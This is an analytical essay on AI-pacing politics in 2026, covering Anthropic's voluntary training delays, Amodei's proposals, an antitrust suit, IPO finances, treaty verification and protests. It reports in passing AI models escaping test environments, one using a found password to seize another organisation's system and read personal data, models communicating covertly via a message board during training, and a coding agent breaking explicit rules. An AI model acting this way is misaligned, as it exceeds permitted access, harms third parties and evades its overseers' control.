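The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. In the summer, some members thought starting earlier was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good, since a delay now mostly adds time before the dangerous period begins.

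They all favoured trying moderate measures immediately, so that labs and auditors could learn how to run stricter ones. Anthropic's 14-day experiment fits that description. Its direct effect is small, but it should show whether a company can keep its researchers away from its best model for that long, and which exceptions they ask for.

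## Commercial motive, trust and who should set the pace

Anthropic made its 2026 concessions while preparing the largest share listing on record. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the rest of the industry to slow down too. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether companies with so much money at stake can set their own limits, and whether they should have any say in their competitors' limits.

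### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face attack, and that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Research on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. With the models of 2026, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

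Amodei's plan had three steps. First, every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. The steps could overlap, but Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first. The second needs its rivals' cooperation, and some help from the US government because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. For the third, Amodei wanted either "ironclad verifiability" or limits loose enough that cheating wouldn't threaten another country's survival, according to the NPR report *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (WKAR).

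Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported a slower pace. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) called the agreement among four top labs a huge leap forward but expected distrust of the industry to prevent quick action. Among the sceptics he quotes, the technology investor Gavin Baker wrote that Amodei was surely sincere and that the plan would also be good for Amodei's business. Both can easily be true, so arguing about Amodei's character won't settle much.

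### Monitoring without penalties

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says but thinks it would be a mistake to let the industry design its own regulation. Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, uses the example of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that banks take them seriously because the government can impose draconian fines. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can report a broken promise, but nobody has to act on the report.

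Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, he expects the money to come from funders who are also deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at a nearby desk, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the scheme to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after Andersen had approved its accounts.

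The Enron case is weak evidence that monitoring works once the government backs it, because the law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, and Andersen faced severe penalties for failing. Many people blamed Andersen's failure on the large consulting fees it also earned from Enron, and Congress responded by restricting what auditors may sell to the companies they audit. So evaluators need independence as well as legal force. METR is more independent than Andersen was, because it takes no payment from the labs. But as the blogger SE Gyges points out in a passage Karpf quotes, Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

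According to Olson of Axios, industry sceptics think METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors. Some people with Washington connections told Axios that they were thinking of starting their own evaluation groups.

Anthropic's training delay shows how much still depends on the company's word, since outsiders never saw either start date. Tech Trenches raises a similar problem with the 14-day waiting period. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as exempt safety research, but he doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days, logs the jobs that use the new model, or publishes the log. The blogger works with AI coding agents every day and gives them a file of rules. One agent twice broke a rule written in capital letters, and the blogger now relies on code that blocks the forbidden action. By that standard, Anthropic's waiting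 period is only a written rule with nothing to enforce it.

### Rules that restrain competitors

Smaller developers worry that the big labs will succeed in slowing everyone down. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that in an industry-wide freeze, the company with the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few labs that already have the most computing power, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies shut out in this way can only sell themselves to the leader or close. David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley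 have also argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading labs could preserve their lead.

This is a good argument against freezing everyone, which Amodei didn't propose. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and the law he outlined in November would apply only to labs at or near the frontier. A limit on the leaders alone helps the companies behind them. If Anthropic waits six weeks while Bellamy's institute continues at the same speed, the gap between them shrinks from six months to about four and a half.

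The cost of complying is a better reason for smaller companies to worry. Under Amodei's proposed law, a lab that got close to the frontier would have to undergo government testing, admit an embedded evaluator and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in research. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic, after its recent $81 billion share sale, can afford this far more easily than a lab still trying to catch up. The government could reduce the problem by paying for the testing, but the wait would still be harder on a company with little money in reserve.

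Businesses that only use AI could also lose out. Chinese start-ups made most of the best open models, and some American companies run them to save money and avoid depending on a frontier lab. Olson expects that any attempt to control AI could lead the US government to restrict those models, and that many of these companies would then revolt.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's AI company. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, to slow down. They argue that the slowdown will give subscribers less for their money. They filed in federal court in Northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

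The plaintiffs don't want AI companies to race. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs recognise the need to slow down, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility for its own conduct. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They therefore share Karpf's distrust of self-regulation and Cohere's dislike of a private slowdown.

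To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because antitrust law allows rivals to reach the same opinion separately. Public endorsements of an essay are weak evidence of an agreement. Altman made the most definite promise that day, which was to match Anthropic on evaluators, and evaluators don't slow a lab down. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver also suggests that he knew the legal limits.

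Altman's willingness to start without a waiver may help the plaintiffs more. But in the post quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), he wrote about building confidence in safety and didn't mention slower training. The plaintiffs also trace the coordination to the July statement on pacing. However, employees signed that statement as individuals, although OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

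None of the four companies had commented by the day after the filing. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the case gives labs a reason to act separately, since a company that delays its own training without consulting a rival hasn't agreed to anything. Anthropic announced its November delay this way.

### Which concessions an insincere lab would avoid

Economists' standard approach to claims that outsiders can't check is to look for signals that someone who is only pretending wouldn't find worth sending. Michael Spence worked this out in the 1970s for job applicants, whose degrees are evidence of ability because weaker applicants find them harder to get.

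Suppose a concession costs a lab *c*. If people take it as proof that the lab is careful, the lab gains *B* in recruits, customers and gentler treatment by regulators. A sincere lab also values the extra safety for its own sake, by an amount *V*. An insincere lab makes the concession if *c* is less than *B*, while a sincere one makes it if *c* is less than *B* + *V*. The concession therefore separates the two only if

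*B* < *c* < *B* + *V*.

If it's cheaper than that, both labs make it. If it's more expensive, neither does.

Outsiders can rarely apply this test exactly, because they don't know these amounts. But they can estimate how likely a sincere lab and an insincere lab each are to make the concession. Someone might start out 50% confident that a lab is sincere, and expect a sincere lab to make the concession 90% of the time. If they think an insincere lab would make it 80% of the time, seeing the concession should raise their confidence to only 53%. If they think an insincere lab would make it 10% of the time, their confidence should rise to 90%.

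Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission, but outsiders don't know how much, so they can learn little from the claim. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the quarter before its October prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. At 80%, new models bring in about $6 billion every six weeks. If Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks, most customers would stay with the existing models, so it would lose only part of this. Losing a tenth would cost it about $600 million.

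That is a lot of money, but the company and its selling shareholders raised about $81 billion in the listing. If a reputation for care made the shares just 1% more valuable, it added about $800 million to the proceeds. An insincere company could therefore have decided that slowing down for six weeks would pay for itself. It could also have decided the opposite, because investors may dislike a company that does this. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from general sale for four months is better evidence of sincerity, since the product was finished and the delay was much longer. But Anthropic would also have faced blame, and perhaps lawsuits, if criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks.

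Anthropic is very unlikely to have invented the delay it described in its October prospectus, because a false prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is weaker evidence of the reason for the delay. Anthropic told investors that it wanted to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A company that cared only about money would want to protect those too. Since the listing, investors can also sue if Amodei misleads them in an essay, which partly answers the complaint about the unseen dates. But the law punishes false statements of fact, and it would be very hard to prove that Amodei was lying if he said in January that he was satisfied with the company's progress on safety.

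Staff could also expose a false claim. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and many would notice if the company started a large training run while telling the public it was waiting. Coxon gave up unvested stock to speak out, and people who report fraud can receive rewards under American securities law. But many employees own shares and would lose money in a scandal. Whistleblowers also can't do much if the company designs a weak concession and then carries it out exactly as promised.

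Anthropic has accepted political damage that a lab only trying to look responsible would probably have avoided. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its tools in certain offensive operations, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, which cites Politico. In its prospectus, the company warned that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, lost government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. This is good evidence that Anthropic will stand by some principles even when doing so hurts the company. It is weaker evidence about capability research, because Anthropic kept training its models while giving up customers and political favour.

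### What the share listing changes

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. Karpf had written two months earlier that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School similarly says that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

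By Zvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would admit evaluators whether or not other labs did, but that the rest of its pacing plan had to apply across the industry. It also said that its business would lose to rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. This is awkward given Amodei's public call for a speed limit on that process, although he wants to limit only its fullest form. A month later, the company went further than its prospectus by announcing the 14-day waiting period unilaterally.

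Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to go faster. Amodei and his six co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock. But the founders have much more freedom to slow down than most chief executives, so they bear more of the responsibility if they don't.

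The bills for computing power are a stronger pressure. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, or about $1.4 billion a week. Anthropic owes most of the total even if sales fall. A slowdown lasting several years could therefore ruin the company, though one lasting six weeks could not. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and expected about $85 billion more from the share sale and a private placement. Together, these would cover about three years of computing bills at the coming year's rate, before counting any revenue or other costs. Anthropic could afford a much longer delay than the one it chose, though it would risk losing customers.

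On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, the shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. Tech Trenches infers that the market didn't see six weeks as a cost. That may be true, but investors had already read about a delay in October, so that day's price is weak evidence of what they think a delay costs. The essay's effect also can't be separated from other influences on the price. MSCI, which runs widely used share indexes, was adding Anthropic at that day's close, and funds that copy the indexes had to buy. The shares were also already recovering. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November, so they had gained about 24% by the last close before the essay.

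The blogger also notes that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that nobody can prove the company planned it. The timing is less suspicious than it looks, because such events were so frequent. Amodei published the first essay ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 and the second eleven days after the listing. Of the 80 days from the first essay to the second, inclusive, 69 were within eleven days of a model release, the public prospectus or the listing.

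### Voluntary rules, binding law and the two governments

President Trump rejected the call to slow down. He called the idea that AI might take over the world a "HOAX", and wrote that only China was happy about it. But on 29 September, 17 days after the essay, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The US government thus accepted some outside checking of the labs, but no limit on how fast they go. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

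Chinese state media were also hostile. China Daily compared the proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, which Alberto quotes, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. They had some reason for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop its companies from training on the outputs of American models. The two governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help them handle an accident, but it doesn't commit either to slowing down.

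The available arrangements differ mainly in what happens when a company breaks the rules:

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who checks | If a company breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own steps | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR inside the company | Bad publicity, and lawsuits if it misled investors |
| White House Accord | The companies and the president | An external auditor | No legal penalty |
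| The law Amodei outlined in November | Congress and a government agency | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | The agency can block the model |

Amodei supports binding law. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic's prospectus is a good example of what a legal duty can achieve. NDTV reports that the company used it to disclose previously unpublished failures. Four models had escaped their test environments and accessed outside computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system, and accessed someone's personal data. The public learned about these incidents because securities law requires a company to tell investors about serious risks. OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares until 2027, so it hasn't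 yet had to publish a similar prospectus.

It's less clear how strict a law Anthropic would support. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, and the full 37-page text soon became public. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Critics said those rules included parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed.

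Within days, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language about the states. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law. His new outline would let the government block a model before any disaster was imminent, which is much stricter than the draft bill, but he names no bill text or sponsor for the speed limit in his essay.

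## What critics ask for instead and how they press for it

Amodei's proposed law would bind every lab at the frontier, but Congress could take years to pass it, or never do so. Many critics want the labs to act before then. They disagree about what to ask for, and their demands would change very different things at a lab tomorrow:

| Demand | What the lab would do tomorrow | Its capability research |
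|---|---|---|
| Stop alone | Halt the work and reassign the staff | Stops |
| Promise to stop if rivals do | Publish the promise | Continues until rivals stop |
| Lobby openly for a halt | Ask governments for a ban and spend money on getting one | Continues until governments act |
| Accept binding limits | Support a law and prepare to comply | Continues, within limits once the law applies |
| Continue more slowly | Delay a training run, or wait before using a new model | Continues at a slower pace |

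### Stopping, or promising to stop

The moral case for a company to stop even if its rivals continue is that it has no right to gamble with other people's lives. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, also argued in his resignation posts that it was arrogant for a private company to accept the race and enter the "endgame" on everyone's behalf. He wrote that anyone who does so should need extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives the posts in Turkish.

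The best objection to a lab pausing alone comes from researchers who strongly favor a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a treaty that could stop AI progress for decades. Yet they argue that if only the cautious stop, everyone else will carry on. They estimate that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A single lab that paused would be caught sooner, because its American rivals are closer.

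Irving's proposal limits the damage to the lab by letting it resume if nobody follows. A longer pause would be much harder on the company. One LessWrong commenter thought that surviving a pause of several years would take unusual qualities in a lab, such as a willingness to fire three quarters of its staff and earn its income by running other people's open models.

A conditional promise would require far less of the labs. The protest group Stop the AI Race demands only that the head of every major lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes this demand from the group's website.

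Whether such promises would help depends on what the labs want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would most like to race while the others stop. Its second choice is for everyone to stop, its third is for everyone to race, and its last is to stop while the others race. Such a lab would keep racing even if it knew that everyone else had stopped, so its promise would be worthless unless someone enforced it.

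But a lab that truly fears what it is building might prefer *S* to *W*. It then wants to stop if it is confident enough that the others will. If *p* is the chance that they do, stopping is the better choice when

*p*(*S* − *W*) > (1 − *p*)(*R* − *L*).

With invented values of 10 for *S*, 8 for *W*, 4 for *R* and 0 for *L*, the lab should stop if *p* is above two thirds. Public promises could raise *p*. Michaël Trazzi, who leads Stop the AI Race, has similarly argued that a coordinated pause would follow if enough lab leaders made the statement.

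An insincere chief executive could make the promise too, confident that some lab somewhere will never stop. The word "credibly" also doesn't specify how anyone would check. Still, a lab leader who says that only competition prevents a pause has little excuse for refusing to promise one.

### Lobbying, obeying and slowing down

Coxon now wants Anthropic to lobby governments, and coordinate with other companies, for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He spoke at a rally outside the company's offices on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. A lab that lobbied for a ban could keep competing until it took effect, and legislators might well listen to a company that asked them to ban its own most valuable research. David Sacks and others would presumably call such lobbying another bid for regulatory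 capture.

A ban also has to define what it prohibits. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO* reports that Sydney von Arx, of the group Ban RSI, said AI systems should not create other AI systems. The group would have to say whether that includes a model that only writes code to filter training data. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would be unsafe to let AI design its successors without supervision. So Anthropic and the protesters disagree mainly about how much of this work to allow under human supervision.

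Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in November, listed eight conditions and promised to leave if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One condition was that Anthropic halt all its AI research and training and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty.

A fifth of Anthropic's cash, including what it expected from selling shares, is about $43 billion. A fifth of a year's revenue, at the third quarter's rate, is about $13 billion. The company's commitments for the year to September 2027, mostly for computing, are larger than the two combined. It probably couldn't pay its bills, though Callender might consider that acceptable.

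A great advantage of binding limits is that rivals must obey them too. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and also wants the government to be able to block a model. He expects officials to face contested judgement calls because so little is known about measuring these risks, but he thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

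Zvi worries that such rules would be ineffective. The major labs already test their models before release, and someone would still have to decide whether a risk report was good enough. He agrees with Amodei that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it complied with every regulation. Neither thinks liability alone is enough. Until a law passes, a lab can support binding limits without changing anything it does.

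Labs have gone further to meet the demand to slow down than any other, and they don't need anyone's permission to do it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That is a good argument for slowing down, and it becomes an argument for stopping if the necessary research will take many years.

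### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

Amodei and Lifland's group disagree mainly about how long the research will take. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". Zvi agrees with him about today's systems, where safeguards solve most of the problems, but not about superintelligence.

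Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. He disagrees, because he doesn't think researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. He thinks they need many more years than the American lead over China would allow, so other countries probably have to slow down too.

His group therefore wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by talks on an international slowdown. The group has designed its own deal, Plan A, but would also accept Plan S, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. American labs would slowly resume work only if the talks failed and China insisted on racing, and the United States would meanwhile try to slow China by other means. At every stage, the group aims to prevent anyone from building AI that could end humanity until people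 know with high confidence how to build it safely.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes powerful AI can be built safely. Zvi points out that the worry about authoritarian states is an objection to pausing without China. He asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, a question Scott Alexander had also raised. Zvi suspects that Amodei would oppose even that pause. If so, Zvi thinks he should say so and rely on the other two reasons.

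In the notation above, this question is whether Amodei prefers *S* to *R*. If he does, he and Lifland mostly disagree about what is feasible, and a convincing way to check on China could lead them to agree. If he doesn't, no treaty would satisfy him, however well governments enforced it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, has given Lifland's side some support. He replied to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* adds that he put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade above 10%. He said the company was doing its best but was not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. His statements are hard to reconcile with confidence that good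 choices will make the risk very small, though they don't show that safe AI is impossible, which is Amodei's condition for stopping.

### How inspectors would verify a halt

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable but lets people keep using existing models. They put much of their effort into verification because neither government would trust the other to comply.

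They start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones that come from only a few suppliers. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Governments would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need constant physical access at first, though devices built into the chips might eventually do some of the checking.

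The rules for new training runs depend on the total number of calculations, in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that a company would break them by repeating the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. That run took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

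The chip limit would make large violations of the training limit slow, though small ones would still be easy. By a rough calculation, if an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, someone running 16 of them at home would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²².

Better algorithms would ruin this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and hardware in a basement could do in nine days what used to take two years. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, though they say they dislike restricting research and would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

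Research would be much harder for inspectors to detect than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do it, which they think makes the task somewhat easier. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines this part of the treaty but leaves open which research to ban. Someone would have to define the banned research first, and the same problem of definition makes a ban on RSI difficult.

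Governments would also need a plan for responding to violations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) listed as open questions how they should respond and which more expensive checks should follow a first warning. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, let countries take other action to disrupt the project. That could mean a serious international confrontation over a data centre. They admit that their treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the monitoring.

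Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* doubts that such treaties can work, since training is almost invisible from the outside and needs only a data centre with the right hardware. But a data centre full of AI chips is relatively easy for a spy agency to find. Time is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the world should stop before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace suggests that, a year later, the world was close to that point or already past it.

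The authors acknowledged that there was no political will for their treaty and suggested working towards it, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The incident hotline that the two governments agreed on in September could count as a very early step.

### Hunger strikes and marches

Protesters have made several of these demands in person. In February 2025, members of the group Stop AI sat down outside OpenAI's offices and called for the company to shut down and for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Police arrested three of them, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

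That September Guido Reichstadter, the group's founder, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. On the first day he delivered a letter to Amodei's desk asking him to stop developing frontier AI and do everything in his power to stop the race (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, soon began a strike outside Google DeepMind in London with a milder demand. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other labs also stopped.

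According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), another protester, Denys Sheremet, joined Trazzi, who ended his hunger strike after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days. Neither company responded, according to UnHerd (2026), but newspapers and technology sites covered the strikes.

Supporters had to explain why anyone would target Anthropic, which many of them considered the more careful company. One argued that so many of its employees cared about safety that a hunger striker at the entrance would start arguments inside. A critic answered that a hunger strike couldn't force Anthropic to do anything and would get attention only from people who already agreed. The critic was right about Anthropic but probably underestimated the attention, since Trazzi went on to organise much larger protests. He led nearly 200 people from Anthropic to OpenAI and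 xAI in March 2026, and about 400 past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July.

Both marches demanded the conditional promise, and no lab has replied to the group directly. Hassabis came closest to answering in January, when a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause and he said, "I think so." Trazzi had asked him for almost exactly this four months earlier, so the strike may have helped prompt the journalist's question. But the remark isn't company policy, and Google DeepMind has kept training models.

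Anthropic's share listing brought more protests. On 17 November, members of Stop AI sang outside Anthropic's headquarters, and the company didn't immediately respond to questions from the local radio station KALW (*Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week*, 2026). AI researchers and local people protested there two days later, on the day of the listing (Katsuyama, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, 2026). UA.News counted about three dozen protesters by eleven in the morning, while IBTimes UK reported more than 100. Both may be right, since people could have arrived later. Stop AI blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four people.

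As the crowds have grown, protesters have raised a wider range of complaints. Some of the July marchers were worried about rents, job losses and the environment, and protesters in New York on listing day also objected to surveillance cameras and immigration enforcement. A broad coalition is harder to ignore, but a lab that paused its research might still not satisfy many of these protesters.

Callender's list is at least specific. Besides the demand about lobbying, he would accept a treaty, or an order from California or the federal government to halt RSI within the country. Anthropic could most easily meet his condition that all its products carry a warning headed "AI might kill everyone". The warning would have to mention how long researchers have discussed the risk and tell users about the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had already warned investors of something similar in its prospectus.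 Some of his other conditions have nothing to do with Anthropic, such as someone inventing a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.

### The employee letter and Coxon's resignation

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* had far more signatories than any protest had marchers. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 the day after it appeared, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Pachocki and, according to Insider.gr, Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan. Because some of the bosses signed it, the statement is hard to treat as staff putting pressure on them.

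The statement's signers also wanted less than many protesters did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with outside support. That made the statement easy for OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse, and neither had to change its plans.

OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack about a week earlier, so it is hard to separate the statement's influence from the accident's. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi thinks people grew more alarmed when they later learned that OpenAI's models could use a shared message board during months of training, which the company noticed only after the attack.

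Coxon made a much more personal criticism by resigning from Anthropic on 8 September. He is 27 and had joined from OpenAI earlier in the year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government action or a coordinated slowdown.

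He also tried to explain why people who fear AI keep building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the danger. People at Anthropic, he said, understand it well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build it first. This explanation is more damaging to Anthropic than an accusation of bad faith, because the company can't answer it by proving that it means well.

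Coxon thought avoiding a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models. He asked researchers whether they wanted to train a superintelligent model without rigorously understanding its mind, and whether they should stay quiet or use the moment to demand different conditions.

### Whether to work at a lab

Remmelt Ellen thinks safety researchers should stay out of the labs. One reply to him was that a less worried person would take the job and do it about as well. That argument is weaker for someone like Coxon than for most employees. If only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, a lab can't easily replace a good one. Coxon spent three years improving pre-training at two companies before he objected in public, and the companies kept the models he had helped build after he left.

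Hubinger's case is a good argument for staying at a lab. He can study Anthropic's newest models, and his remark that the company has no plan is credible because he would know if it had one. Like Coxon, he has told the public that AI could kill everyone, and he has kept his job. So employees can speak out, at least at Anthropic, though the company kept training models after he spoke out.

The pressure to conform is usually subtler than a threat of dismissal. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, said at the time of the November rally that some Anthropic employees had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit their fears in private. An employee may sincerely believe that Anthropic has to win because everyone else would be worse. But that belief also makes it much easier to keep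 a well-paid and interesting job, so anyone who holds it should be somewhat suspicious of it.

Managers can also remove the people who disagree, so safety staff have influence only as long as their managers allow it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern in which idealistic employees run into obstacles and speak out, and the company then breaks up their team and says the work is now everybody's responsibility. It gives examples from Meta and Google as well as OpenAI, where Jan Leike's resignation fits the pattern.

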